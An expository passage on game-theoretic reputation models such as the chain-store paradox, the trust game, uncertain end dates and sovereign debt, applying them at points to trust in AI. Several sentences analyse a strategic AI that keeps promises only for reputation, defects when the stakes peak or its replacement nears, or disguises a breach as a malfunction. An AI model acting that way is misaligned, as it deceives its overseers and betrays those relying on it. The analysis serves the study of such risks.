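A single observed concession destroys even a patient monopolist's reputation. Kreps and Wilson anticipated the objection that making reputation so fragile biased the model in favour of reputation effects, and they agreed that it did. A weak monopolist is willing to accept the losses from a fight because giving in would end its ability to deter later entrants. If entrants forgave an occasional lapse, it would have less reason to avoid one.

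In the original model, entrants learn about the monopolist only from its conduct. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2025) let everyone also see a noisy outside signal of the monopolist's type at the end of each stage. A weak monopolist's reputation then tends to decline over time even if it always fights. A longer game gives it more to protect, but also gives the signals more time to reveal its type. Dilmé and Kolb proved that in long games, a small prior probability that the monopolist is strong still deters entry if fighting costs less than a certain threshold, but not if it costs more. The threshold stays finite even for a perfectly patient monopolist, since it can expect to keep its reputation for only a limited number of stages. If the signals are informative enough, some priors are too low to deter the first entrant however long the game is.

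For an AI, the signal could come from interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of neural networks. Such research would help people learn the AI's motives. It could also weaken a strategic AI's reason to behave well in the meantime, if the AI expected people to discover its motives however it behaved.

### When both sides have a reputation

In the basic model only the monopolist has a reputation to protect, and the result is the same whether it faces N different entrants or the same one N times. Kreps and Wilson then make the monopolist uncertain about the entrant as well. A single entrant plays every stage, and with probability γ it is strong, meaning it would rather enter than stay out even if the monopolist fights. A strong entrant always enters and a strong monopolist always fights, so whoever backs down first reveals that it is weak, and the other side profits for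 the rest of the game.

The result is a war of attrition, in which each side loses by continuing and hopes that the other will quit. The calculations are simplest if the stages are so short and frequent that time is almost continuous. A weak monopolist loses 1 per unit of time while the fight lasts and gains a × t if the entrant gives up with time t remaining. A weak entrant loses 1 − b per unit of time and gains b × t if the monopolist gives up. Each weak player gives up at a random moment, at a rate that makes the other's loss from holding out a little longer equal to its expected gain from winning the prize in that time.

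Suppose a = 3/2, b = 1/2 and π = 1/8. The two reputations are then evenly matched if γ is 1/4. If γ is only 1/10, the entrant starts at a disadvantage and has a 60% chance of backing down at once. If it enters instead, the monopolist's belief that the entrant is strong jumps to 1/4, and the contest continues on even terms. As long as neither side gives up, each becomes more convinced that the other is strong. By the time one eighth of the game remains, any weak player has given up, so if the fight is still going on, both sides are strong and it continues to the end.

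A weak monopolist gains much less from its reputation here than in the one-sided game. In the continuous version of that game, it keeps the entrant out and collects a payoff of a until the last instant. Here it can expect 60% of that against an entrant with γ = 1/10, and nothing against an evenly matched entrant.

The war of attrition arises only when both sides have a reputation to protect over many future rounds. If the monopolist instead faces a series of entrants that all have the same motives but play only once each, the first entrant has little reason to pretend to be tough. If it is weak, it nearly always stays out, and a weak monopolist will often fight the first few entrants to deter later ones.

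### Beliefs after unexpected moves

The equilibrium depends partly on how entrants would interpret moves that neither type is expected to make. Early in the game, both types are expected to fight, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what entrants should believe if the monopolist acquiesces. Kreps and Wilson assume that entrants would then be sure it was weak, though the equilibrium would also hold if entrants were slightly less sure. But if an early concession didn't change entrants' beliefs, a weak monopolist would concede rather than fight, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

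Other beliefs can support different equilibria. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two stages, b = 1/2 and a prior of 2/3 that the monopolist is strong. Entrant 2 enters, and the monopolist acquiesces whichever type it is. Entrant 1 then stays out. If the monopolist had fought, entrant 1 would have taken this as a sign of weakness, lowered its belief from 2/3 to 1/4, and entered. The strong monopolist therefore acquiesces to keep entrant 1 out, even though it would otherwise prefer to fight. This is a sequential equilibrium, but it is hard to see why a fight should make anyone think the monopolist is more likely to be weak.

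To exclude such cases, Kreps and Wilson require "plausible" beliefs. If two histories are the same except that the monopolist fought in some stages of one where it acquiesced in the other, an entrant must think the monopolist at least as likely to be strong after the history with more fights. Except when π exactly equals one of the entrants' cutoffs, every sequential equilibrium with plausible beliefs then leads to the same play. The condition is mild in this game and much easier to accept than the belief it rules out, but it adds to the original definition of sequential equilibrium. That definition requires only that beliefs after unexpected moves be limits of beliefs that Bayes' rule would produce if players made every possible move with some small probability. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, later corrected one of Kreps and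 Wilson's claims about beliefs of this kind.

Another objection concerns entrants who are certain that the monopolist is weak. In the equilibrium as Kreps and Wilson present it, these entrants never change their minds, even if a monopolist that conceded once fights every later entrant. Nöldeke and van Damme, in *Switching Away From Probability One Beliefs*, find restrictions of this kind dubious in repeated signalling games and argue that they tend to force too much pooling. The Kreps–Wilson result survives this objection. After such a fight, entrants could instead raise their belief that the monopolist is strong to the point where the next one is indifferent about entering, and the course of play would not change. The proof of uniqueness requires only that beliefs be plausible.

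### Where the strong type comes from

Kreps and Wilson assume a small chance that the monopolist is strong, and this assumption matters more than the small probability suggests. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, considered games in which everyone knows that the true payoffs are close to the original ones. Their theorem covers games whose single round has only one reasonable outcome, such as the prisoner's dilemma. If the possible differences in payoff are small enough, cooperation unravels however many rounds there are. In these games, a small doubt about a player's motives can therefore sustain a reputation only if those motives might be very different from the ones assumed.

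The outcome also depends on which types the analyst treats as possible. Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could obtain almost any result by choosing the small initial doubt cleverly, and they added that game theory offers no help with that choice. Weinstein and Yildiz note that Fudenberg and Maskin later proved a folk theorem this way in 1986. Rosenthal had wanted to assign probabilities directly to people's behaviour. Kreps and Wilson admit that they avoided arbitrary assumptions about behaviour by making arbitrary assumptions about information instead.

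The monopolist may be the strong type because it committed itself earlier to fight, for example by giving its managers contracts that reward them for fighting entrants. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) asked whether a rational monopolist would choose such a commitment. In their model, the monopolist has, with a small probability, a device that binds it to a complete plan of where to fight and where to acquiesce. Entrants see a signal of the plan that is almost always accurate. In the only equilibrium they find, the monopolist never commits itself to fight and every entrant enters, so the model fully reproduces Selten's paradox.

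Their argument begins with the case where nobody can see the monopolist's plan. Suppose the plan includes some fights, and consider the last market where it calls for one. Planning to fight there is worthwhile only if it keeps that entrant out. But a monopolist without the device has an incentive to copy the plan until then, so the entrant has learned nothing and still thinks the device unlikely. The entrant also knows that a monopolist without the device will now give in, because it has no later entrant to deter. The entrant therefore comes in, and the monopolist would have done better to leave this fight out of its plan. The same reasoning then rules out the fight before it, and so on, so a rational plan contains no fights.

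An almost accurate signal does not help the monopolist. In equilibrium, entrants already know which plan a rational monopolist with the device would choose. If the signal shows another plan, they attribute it to error, so they have no reason to pay attention to the signal. The monopolist could therefore drop a planned fight without changing what entrants expect. This extends a result in *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) that even slight noise in observing a first mover's choice can remove the advantage of moving first.

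The result depends on a restriction to definite plans. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which players randomise and commitment keeps almost all of its value when the noise is small. They proposed an equilibrium selection theory that favours it. Adolph and Wolfstetter did not allow commitments to random plans, and they acknowledge that similar equilibria might exist in their model. They regard the selection theory as unusual because it rejects an equilibrium in which every player would strictly lose by deviating and selects one in which players are only indifferent.

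Their result also doesn't affect the original model when the monopolist simply enjoys fighting, because it did not choose that taste. The same would be true of an AI that acquired a disposition to keep promises during training. The mind imagined in *Honorable AI* does choose its commitment, but it never lies, so people can find out whether it has made one by asking. If they could not tell its honest answer from a lie, a strategic AI would gain nothing by binding itself.

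## Reputation for keeping promises: Milgrom–Roberts, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

The strong monopolist in the Kreps–Wilson model fights because it prefers fighting to sharing a market. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, resolved the chain-store paradox without such a preference. Every incumbent that makes choices in their model loses by fighting. Entrants stay away because they see a small chance that the incumbent follows a rule instead of choosing. This brings the theory closer to promise-keeping, since a committed promise-keeper also follows a rule whatever the consequences.

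### A rule in place of a taste

Milgrom and Roberts were answering economists who thought predation, or selling at a loss to hurt a rival, was irrational. These economists argued that the loss is certain, that a rival who knows the low prices are temporary can wait for them to end, and that raising prices again may attract new rivals. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, predation never pays within a single market. The incumbent gets 1 from a market that nobody enters, 0 from one it shares and less than 0 from one where it preys on the entrant. Predation can still pay by deterring later entry. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that this happened when Procter & Gamble took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States. The price wars with Maxwell House may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City.

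Entrants think that the incumbent almost certainly weighs the consequences of its actions, as Selten's store does. But they allow odds of ε to 1 that it automatically preys on every entrant, and δ to 1 that it automatically shares every market. They could have these doubts because the firm may be involved in a larger contest that they cannot see, may have bound itself in advance, or may be run by a group whose members want different things, so that its decisions don't maximise anything.

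Ordinary incumbents differ in how much predation costs them, and entrants differ in what they could earn elsewhere. Each firm knows only its own figure. These differences make randomising unnecessary. In each market, an ordinary incumbent that has always preyed so far preys again only if its cost is below a cutoff, and otherwise shares. The cutoff is higher when more markets remain, and in the last market no ordinary incumbent preys. Sharing once still destroys the reputation permanently.

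Kreps and Wilson had to exclude implausible beliefs to get a single prediction, but the Milgrom–Roberts game has only one sequential equilibrium even without that condition. The implausible equilibrium described earlier required a strong monopolist to give in so as not to look weak, which an incumbent that follows a fixed rule cannot do. In an endless version of the game with no doubt about the incumbent's type, Milgrom and Roberts found uncountably many equilibria, including one in which the incumbent never preys.

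The only effect of a possible incumbent that always shares is to encourage some entrant to test the incumbent early. Milgrom and Roberts add that entrants could suspect the incumbent of preying until exactly k markets remain and then never again, for any k. The equilibrium would keep its general shape as long as entrants assigned at least some minimum probability to the incumbent always preying. The corresponding suspicion about an AI is that it will keep its word until a fixed date and then stop. If the analogy holds, a slight suspicion of this kind would not prevent people from relying on the AI early on, provided they also saw some chance that it would never stop keeping its word.

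### How much doubt is enough

Suppose every entrant could earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what it would get from entering unopposed. It then enters only if it thinks the chance of predation is below one quarter, so each act of predation at least quadruples the probability that the incumbent follows the always-prey rule. If the incumbent preys on every entrant, then however many markets there are, at most four firms will enter when ε is one in a thousand, nine when it is one in a million and 14 when it is one in a billion.

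If the number of markets is fixed and ε shrinks towards zero, predation disappears. Fewer ordinary incumbents are willing to prey, so the first entrant faces little risk and enters. But if that entrant meets predation, the next one still stays out with a probability that does not shrink to zero. With two markets, this probability approaches the smallest loss that any ordinary incumbent takes by preying, divided by the discount factor ρ (or 1, if that is smaller). If the loss is 0.45 and ρ is 0.9, the probability is one half. A higher probability would make preying worthwhile for some ordinary incumbents, so predation would no longer be good evidence of the rule. At a lower probability, no ordinary incumbent would prey, so predation would prove that the incumbent follows the rule and would deter every entrant.

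Predation is also rare in a long game with a fixed ε, but there it is rare because the threat is credible and most potential entrants stay out.

How large a loss an incumbent will accept depends on how often it can use the reputation. Let s be the share of entrants that would come in even if they were certain to meet predation. In the early rounds of a very long game, an ordinary incumbent preys if its loss is less than

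ρ(1 − s) / (1 − ρ(1 − s)).

With s at zero, the incumbent will accept a loss of up to nine times the value of a market to itself if ρ is 0.9, but only one times that value if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.9 and one entrant in ten would come in regardless, the limit falls to about 4.3 times. Patience also has an indirect effect, because a more patient incumbent preys more readily, which discourages entry and makes predation still more worthwhile. Milgrom and Roberts also expected other kinds of reputation to be more valuable the more often they are used. They suggested that social mobility might therefore have a drawback, since people who move often have less use for a reputation for honesty.

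### Knowing what the others know

Milgrom and Roberts also work out a small example of how reputation can survive when every entrant knows the incumbent's motives but this is not common knowledge. The example has two entrants. Predation costs the incumbent 0.2. An entrant gets 1 if the incumbent shares, 0 if it preys, and 0.8 by staying out. Three situations are equally likely:

| Situation | Incumbent | First entrant | Second entrant |
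|---|---|---|---|
| **A: the incumbent preys automatically** | knows it is A | knows it is A | thinks it could be A or B |
| **B: the incumbent is ordinary** | thinks it could be B or C | knows it is B | thinks it could be A or B |
| **C: the incumbent is ordinary** | thinks it could be B or C | knows it is C | knows it is C |

Suppose the true situation is C, so both entrants know that the incumbent is ordinary. If the incumbent shares with the first entrant, the second will also enter, and the incumbent gets nothing. If it preys, the result depends on what the second entrant knows, and the incumbent considers B and C equally likely. In B, the second entrant would see an even chance of meeting an automatic predator, so it would stay out for a certain 0.8 rather than enter for an average of 0.5. The incumbent would end with 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In C, the second entrant enters anyway, and the incumbent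 ends with −0.2. Preying therefore gives the incumbent an average of 0.3, compared with zero from sharing, so it preys.

The first entrant foresees this and stays out, even though it knows that the incumbent is ordinary, the incumbent knows that it knows, and so on without end. The threat works only because the incumbent isn't sure what the second entrant knows. Kreps and Wilson add that even a monopolist that knows all the entrants know it is weak may fight early on, to persuade later entrants that it doesn't realize they know.

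The same reasoning suggests that who learns of an AI's motives could matter as much as what they learn. If one company privately found out that an AI was strategic, the AI might still keep its promises to protect its reputation with everyone else. It would have less reason to do so if the finding were public.

### Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma

In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players cheat from the first round if their motives and rationality are common knowledge. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) asked what happens if player 2 thinks there is a small probability δ that player 1 can only play tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

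In the ten-round game described earlier, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 10 and its partner loses 5. If a strategic player 1 cheats when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, it reveals that it is strategic. The usual backward induction then applies, so both players cheat in every later round, and player 1 gets at most 10 from that round on.

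With these payoffs, imitating tit-for-tat is certainly better for player 1 than cheating when more than 8/δ + 2 rounds remain. Player 2 could cooperate until player 1 first cheated and then cheat forever. This earns 5 a round against a real tit-for-tat player and loses at most 5 against a strategic one. Player 2's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well on average, so its expected payoff rises by at least 5δ with each additional round. If player 1 imitates tit-for-tat, it can fall at most 15 behind player 2, because it answers each act of cheating in the next round. Player 1's payoff therefore also rises with the number of rounds left.

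If δ is 0.1, this means 82 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a strategic player 1 behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 918, so player 2 learns nothing about its type during those rounds. The number of rounds in which either player cheats has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. Cheating can still occur early, but only in equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are not tight and that one should expect much less cheating than the limits allow.

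Whether cooperation is possible depends on what the players are unsure about. Tit-for-tat bases each move on the previous round, so a preference for particular outcomes within a round does not produce it. If player 2 is unsure only about player 1's payoffs within each round, and player 2's own payoffs are common knowledge, both cheat throughout. If each thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria without cooperation.

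Kreps and colleagues also describe a case in which player 2 knows that player 1 is strategic, but player 1 isn't sure that player 2 knows. Player 1 keeps imitating tit-for-tat to try to deceive player 2. Player 2 pretends to be deceived because it also gains from the cooperation.

### Promises with constant stakes

In the trust game, only one side makes a promise. If a truster who relies on it gains G when the trustee keeps the promise and loses L when the trustee breaks it, the trust threshold is

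p* = L / (G + L).

Suppose the game has a known number of rounds with the same stakes in each, and the truster starts with a prior π that the trustee is the committed type. The Kreps–Wilson solution applies, with keeping a promise in place of fighting and p* in place of b. When n rounds remain, the truster relies on the trustee if its belief that the trustee is committed is above (p*)ⁿ. Once the belief is below the next round's cutoff, a strategic trustee keeps its promise with the probability at which a kept promise raises the belief exactly to that cutoff.

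Camerer and Weigelt (1988) used a game of this kind in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, with one borrower seeking loans from eight lenders in turn. A lender prefers a repaid loan to no loan, and no loan to a default. An ordinary borrower likes defaulting best and getting no loan least, but a few borrowers prefer repaying to defaulting. Schmidt (1994) explains in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* that nobody would lend if everyone knew the borrower was ordinary. If there is a small chance that the borrower prefers repaying, lenders lend early in the game and ordinary borrowers repay them.

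Nobody tests a chain store with a good enough reputation, but in the trust game a truster who relies on a promise sees whether the trustee keeps it, which adds to the trustee's record. The table shows a trustee that keeps every promise, starting from a prior of 1/10. The truster gains as much from a kept promise as it loses from a broken one, so p* is 1/2.

| Rounds left | Belief before the round | Chance that a strategic trustee keeps its promise | Overall chance of a kept promise | Truster's choice | Belief after a kept promise |
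|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 or more** | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | relies | 1/10 |
| **4** | 1/10 | 7/9 | 4/5 | relies | 1/8 |
| **3** | 1/8 | 3/7 | 1/2 | indifferent | 1/4 |
| **2** | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | indifferent | 1/2 |
| **1** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | indifferent | 1 |

The endgame lasts four rounds, as it did for the chain store with the same numbers. In a game of 20 rounds, a strategic trustee keeps its first 16 promises with certainty. In the last three rounds, the truster is indifferent between relying on the trustee and refusing. With the payoffs from the promise game (5 for keeping, 10 for breaking), the truster relies half the time in these rounds, which makes a strategic trustee indifferent between taking 10 now and taking 5 now with an even chance of 10 in the next round. If the truster refuses once, the trustee cannot build its reputation in that round. Its reputation is then too low for the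 remaining rounds, so the truster never relies on it again.

A strategic trustee can expect 90 over the 20 rounds, and the truster can expect 83. Both would get nothing if it were common knowledge that the trustee was strategic. Discounting leaves the cutoffs unchanged as long as ρ is at least 1/2, which is also the critical value in the endless game.

The result is very different if the truster loses 99 times as much from a breach as it gains from a kept promise, which makes the trust threshold 0.99. With the same prior of 1/10, the endgame lasts 230 rounds, because 0.99 must be raised to the 230th power to fall below 1/10. In a game of fewer than 230 rounds, the truster never relies on the trustee. In a game of 300 rounds, a strategic trustee is certain to keep its first 70 promises.

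During this long endgame, the truster relies only if it sees at most a 1% chance of a breach. A kept promise is therefore weak evidence and raises the truster's belief that the trustee is committed by only about 1% of its current value, so a low prior takes hundreds of rounds to rise high enough for the truster to rely in the last round. When losses are much larger than gains, the endgame lasts roughly (L/G) × ln(1/π) rounds, so doubling the loss roughly doubles its length. A higher prior shortens the endgame, but even a truster who initially thinks the trustee is as likely to be committed as not faces 69 rounds.

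With the trustee's payoffs unchanged, trust would usually end soon after the endgame began, nearly always because the truster refused. The truster would still rely only half the time when indifferent, and a single refusal ends trust permanently. This frequency is peculiar to equilibria in which players randomise, because the truster must rely just often enough to keep a strategic trustee indifferent. If a breach paid the trustee 100 instead of 10, the truster would have to rely 95% of the time. The 230-round figure doesn't depend on the trustee's payoffs in this way, but it assumes that the truster risks the same large loss in every round, whereas an AI might be able to do serious harm only near the end.

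### What a clean record can show

In a game of 1,000 rounds where the truster gains as much from a kept promise as it loses from a broken one, a strategic trustee keeps its first 996 promises with certainty. A trustee of the type that always keeps its promises does the same, so the truster's belief that it faces that type is still 1/10 after all 996. The truster was right to rely on the trustee in those rounds, but only because enough rounds remained.

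After 996 kept promises, someone who judged the trustee by its record alone would greatly overestimate the chance that it keeps the next one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a chance from past successes, puts that chance at 99.9%. In the model, it is 80% in that round and 50% in each later round in which the truster relies on the trustee. The first 996 kept promises left the belief that the trustee is committed at 1/10, but the next three would raise it to 1/2.

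A long record is informative if untrustworthy parties tend to fail along the way. According to *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, a reputation for repaying takes time to become effective when many new borrowers are bad risks. Until then, borrowers with short records face more severe incentive problems and are the most likely to accept restrictive terms or extra monitoring by a bank. Similarly, an AI's long record of keeping promises is informative if an AI with other motives would probably have broken one by now.

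In Schmidt's version of the lending game, chance sometimes replaces a player's intended action with a random one, and nobody else can tell when. So a missed payment may mean that the borrower has defaulted or that the cheque got lost in the post. A lender may therefore give more time to a reliable borrower but not to one with a bad record.

If lenders act only on their beliefs about the borrower, complete pooling is no longer possible. If both types always meant to repay, a missed payment would give lenders no information about the borrower's type, so they would not react to it and a strategic borrower could default without consequences. In equilibrium, the strategic borrower must sometimes default on purpose, which makes each repayment slight evidence of commitment. An AI that could pass off a broken promise as a malfunction would be in a similar position.

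## Endings without a fixed date

In the reputation models of Kreps and Wilson and of Milgrom and Roberts, both sides know from the start which round is the last. Most real dealings end in other ways, which differ in who knows the date and what causes the end.

| Ending | Who knows the date | What brings it about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | both sides, as common knowledge | an arrangement made beforehand | a lease that runs out |
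| **Random** | nobody | chance | a business partner's sudden death |
| **Private** | only the side that will leave | something the other side cannot see | a colleague who has secretly accepted another job |
| **Chosen** | nobody for certain, though others may be able to work it out | one side, when leaving is worth more to it than staying | a borrower that stops repaying |

An ending can move from one row to another. For example, a private ending becomes a fixed one if the colleague announces the new job. Players may also try to prevent an ending. In *Reputation and Risk in Regimes* (2024), autocrats suppress dissent to prevent revolutions, even though doing so also hurts them.

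### A random end

Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (5 each if both cooperate, 10 for a lone cheat, nothing if both cheat). After every round, another follows with probability c. Both players cooperate until one cheats, then both cheat in every later round.

The calculation is the same as for the endless promise game, with c in place of the discount factor. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 5 / (1 − c) ≥ 10, that is, when c ≥ 1/2. For other payoffs, the critical value is

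(payoff of a lone cheat − payoff from cooperation) / (payoff of a lone cheat − payoff when both cheat).

For example, if a lone cheat got 30 instead of 10, c would have to be at least 5/6. If the player is also impatient, the product cρ must reach the critical value.

When c, the chance of another round, is one half, a game lasts only two rounds on average, yet perfectly rational players can cooperate in it. Unraveling never starts, because there is no round that both players know is the last. The chance of another round is still c however many rounds they have played. They can cooperate even in the last round, because they find out that it was the last only afterwards.

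The result depends on c staying high enough. Suppose both players know that the chance of another round will drop to 0.4 after round 50 and stay there. With these payoffs, neither player cooperates after round 50 in any equilibrium. Round 50 then works like a known last round, and cooperation unravels back to the start. A known upper limit on the length of the game has the same effect, even if the game will probably end long before reaching it.

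Dealing more often helps by raising c. If a relationship has a 40% chance of surviving each year and the parties deal once a year, c is 0.4, which is too low. If they deal every month, with smaller stakes in the same proportions, c is about 0.93. The benefit assumes that each side notices a breach before the next deal.

### Dates that are not common knowledge

Cooperation can survive even if both players know almost exactly when the game will end, as long as their knowledge is not common knowledge. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, proved this for an extremely small departure from common knowledge. Players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin. With probability 1 − ε, they know it exactly, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, for a number of layers equal to ε times the number of rounds.

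A game of 1,000 rounds with ε at 1% has ten layers. Each step of backward induction uses up one layer, so the induction runs for roughly ten steps and doesn't reach the early rounds. Neyman found that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can then come close to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players know the number of rounds to within one, but the equilibria are only Nash equilibria.

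An experiment in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) illustrates the mechanism. The experimenters give one player the true number of rounds, R, and the other R − 5, and neither knows which number it has. A player who receives 20 knows that the game will end after round 20 or round 25. But its partner may have received 25 and think that the game could last 30 rounds. That partner would have to allow for the possibility that the first player had received 30 and thought the game could last 35. Both players are certain that the game is finite, but no round is commonly known to be the last possible one. Cooperation until the second-last round and cheating throughout are then both subgame-perfect equilibrium outcomes.

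*Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games* (Renault, 1997) reached a similar conclusion for players who each know an upper limit on the game's length but think the other might overestimate it. These are all possibility results, which remove the proof that cooperation must fail but don't show that players will cooperate.

Real partners often know when they themselves will leave but not when the other will. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, gives each of two players a private departure date, and the game ends when either one leaves. Suppose each player has a 90% chance of staying from one round to the next, independently of the other. Each cheats in its own last round and until then cooperates as long as its partner does.

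A player with two rounds left can still have a reason to cooperate. Cooperating gives up 5 now but brings 10 in the next round if the partner is still cooperating then. The partner will be, unless its own departure comes by that round, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The average gain is therefore 8.1, against a loss of 5. In general, cooperation requires the product of the two chances of staying to be at least 1/2, which is the same condition as when neither player knows its own date.

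If one event makes both players leave, such as the bankruptcy of their employer, each can infer the other's date from its own. Salmi supposes that the two dates are identical with probability α and independent otherwise. With these payoffs, the simple strategy can work only if α is below 1/3. At higher values, a player with two rounds left thinks its partner is too likely to cheat in the next round, whatever happens in this one. Cooperation is still possible for α close to 1 if the game is likely to be long, but the players must start randomising as their dates approach. Continued cooperation then makes each player think the dates are less likely to coincide. The reasoning resembles the endgame in Kreps and Wilson's model, although no player here is a committed type.

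In the promise game, the truster is worse off when only the trustee knows the end date than when neither side does. Suppose any round has a 10% chance of being the last. If neither side knows when the last round has come, a strategic trustee keeps every promise, because c is 0.9 and needs to be only 0.5. If the trustee knows and the truster doesn't, the trustee keeps every promise except the last one. The truster faces a 10% chance of a breach in each round, so it should still rely on the trustee if its trust threshold is 1/2, but not if the threshold is 0.99. If the date is common knowledge, the truster never relies on the trustee.

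A truster who controls when the relationship ends therefore has reason to keep the date from the trustee. For example, people who plan to replace an AI system would do better not to let it learn the date if they think it is behaving well only for the sake of later dealings.

### An end that one side chooses

A party that can choose when to leave can wait for a moment when leaving gains it more than usual. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an adviser whose motives the decision-maker does not know. A friend wants the decisions to turn out well and tells the truth. An enemy wants them to turn out badly, but it loses its influence once it is caught in a lie. It therefore tells the truth until a decision is important enough to be worth losing that influence, and then it lies. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies the idea to politics and describes such partnerships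 as lasting until someone exploits the trust they have built. Its examples include spies who pass on information.

In a simplified version, when the enemy lies depends on the stakes. Suppose that on a decision of size s, the enemy gains s if its lie succeeds and loses s if its honest advice helps. A trusting decision-maker faces three decisions of size 1 and then one of size 10. The enemy gains 1 by lying at once and 10 − 3 = 7 by waiting for the large decision. If all four decisions were of size 1, waiting for the last would give it 1 − 3 = −2, so it would do better to lie at once. An enemy whom the decision-maker only half trusts has another reason to start honestly, because a better record makes a later lie more effective.

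A strategic trustee in the promise game can be more patient than an enemy, since it also gains from the promises it keeps. Suppose there are six rounds, and all payoffs in round 4 are ten times as large as in the others. The truster's prior is 0.6, above its threshold of 0.5, so it relies on the trustee until the first breach.

| First breach | Stakes in that round | Trustee's total payoff |
|---|---|---|
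| **Round 1** | 1 | 10 |
| **Round 2** | 1 | 15 |
| **Round 3** | 1 | 20 |
| **Round 4** | 10 | 115 |
| **Round 5** | 1 | 75 |
| **Round 6** | 1 | 80 |

The trustee breaks its promise on the large deal in round 4, giving up the two rounds that would have followed. If the end were equally likely to come in any of the six rounds, it would fall on the large deal one time in six, but the trustee picks that round every time. Both types act alike until then, so a clean record leaves the truster's prior of 0.1 unchanged, and the truster should refuse the large deal.

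The trustee would keep even the large promise if enough ordinary rounds remained. Breaking it brings 100 instead of 50, an immediate gain of 50. A trustee that cheats only in the last of n further ordinary rounds earns 5(n − 1) + 10 from them, which exceeds 50 when n is at least 10.

Whether a strategic trustee keeps its promises therefore depends on how large the current stakes are compared with those still to come, so the danger is greatest when the stakes peak. If the stakes in an endless game grow by a factor g in every round, the condition for keeping promises changes from ρ ≥ 1/2 to ρg ≥ 1/2 (for ρg below 1), so growth makes the trustee more reliable today. With ρ at 0.9 and stakes that halve each round, ρg is 0.45 and the trustee breaks its promise immediately.

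### A borrower that can do without loans

Governments can choose when to break a promise to foreign lenders, since no higher authority can force them to pay. Many economists thought governments repay so that they can borrow again. In Grossman and Van Huyck's *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988), lenders excuse a default in circumstances that both sides implicitly understood beforehand would justify it, but stop trusting a government that repudiates its debt without such an excuse. Repudiation then costs a government more in lost loans than it saves, so governments sometimes default but never repudiate.

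Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argued in *Sovereign Debt* that the threat to withhold loans cannot support any lending to a small country. The argument depends on what a defaulter may still do. In their 1988 working paper, lenders can refuse a defaulter all further loans, but the country can still hold assets abroad and buy insurance if it pays in advance. Courts in the investors' own countries make them honour these contracts.

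*Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (Cole and Kehoe, 1997) gives a simple proof in which a government can start a project every second year. With illustrative numbers, the project costs 1 and yields 2 a year later, and the interest rate is 25%. The government starts with no money, so it borrows 1. A year later it has 2 and owes 1.25. If it always repays, it can spend 0.75 every second year.

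If the government defaults the first time the loan falls due, it can put 0.80 of its 2 in a Swiss bank and spend 1.20. A year later the deposit has grown to 1, which pays for the next project. The government can repeat this forever, so it has 1.20 to spend every second year and never needs another loan. Defaulting is better than repaying, however patient the government is. Lenders can foresee the default, so they don't make the first loan.

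Bulow and Rogoff's general argument covers borrowers that face uncertain income and want loans as a form of insurance. A country's debt can never exceed the value of all its future output, so at some point the debt reaches its greatest share of that value. The country can then default and put what it would have repaid into contracts paid for in advance, which can protect it at least as well as its lenders did and cost less than the repayments. The argument therefore rules out any debt above zero. The borrower would always reach a point at which it no longer wanted the relationship, even though the game has no last round.

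Lending is still possible if creditors can punish a defaulter directly, for instance by obstructing its trade or seizing its assets abroad. They can safely lend up to the present value of the penalties. At an interest rate of 25%, if the penalty is 0.1 a year starting immediately, they can lend up to 0.5. A good repayment record does not raise this limit. The Soviet repayment of tsarist debt to Switzerland fits this account well, because the Swiss authorities could block a new bond issue.

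According to most replies, a defaulter cannot replace its lenders so easily. Earlier models assumed, often implicitly, that a country could not save after a default. Cole and Kehoe describe a model by Pesendorfer in which a government has to insure itself with existing financial assets and cannot hold negative amounts of any of them. It may then have to bear risks that its lenders would have covered, which can be reason enough to repay. Other authors assumed that a country could not use its own foreign currency to import investment goods. Bulow and Rogoff replied that lenders who can impose such a restriction are interfering with the country's trade, which is a direct sanction.

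Bulow and Rogoff also conceded some limits to their theorem. Reputation can support debt up to the cost of switching lenders, which they thought was small. The theorem does not directly apply if investors cannot observe the country's circumstances, because a default might then make them more pessimistic and worsen the terms of its insurance. It does not require lenders to know the country's exact preferences, provided they are sure that it prefers more to less. A committed type that would repay even at a loss falls outside this condition, and lenders could still lend to a country they thought sufficiently likely to be that type.

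Cole and Kehoe accept that a defaulter can save and that reputation within lending alone cannot support debt. They show that repayment can still be worthwhile if a country that defaults would also lose other relationships whose benefits last. The historical evidence does not settle the matter. Bulow and Rogoff cite studies finding that poor countries' access to credit depended on their trade and output, not on their past repayments. Cole and Kehoe cite a study of defaults by American states in the 1840s as a sign that direct sanctions mattered little.

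### What the departing side has without the other

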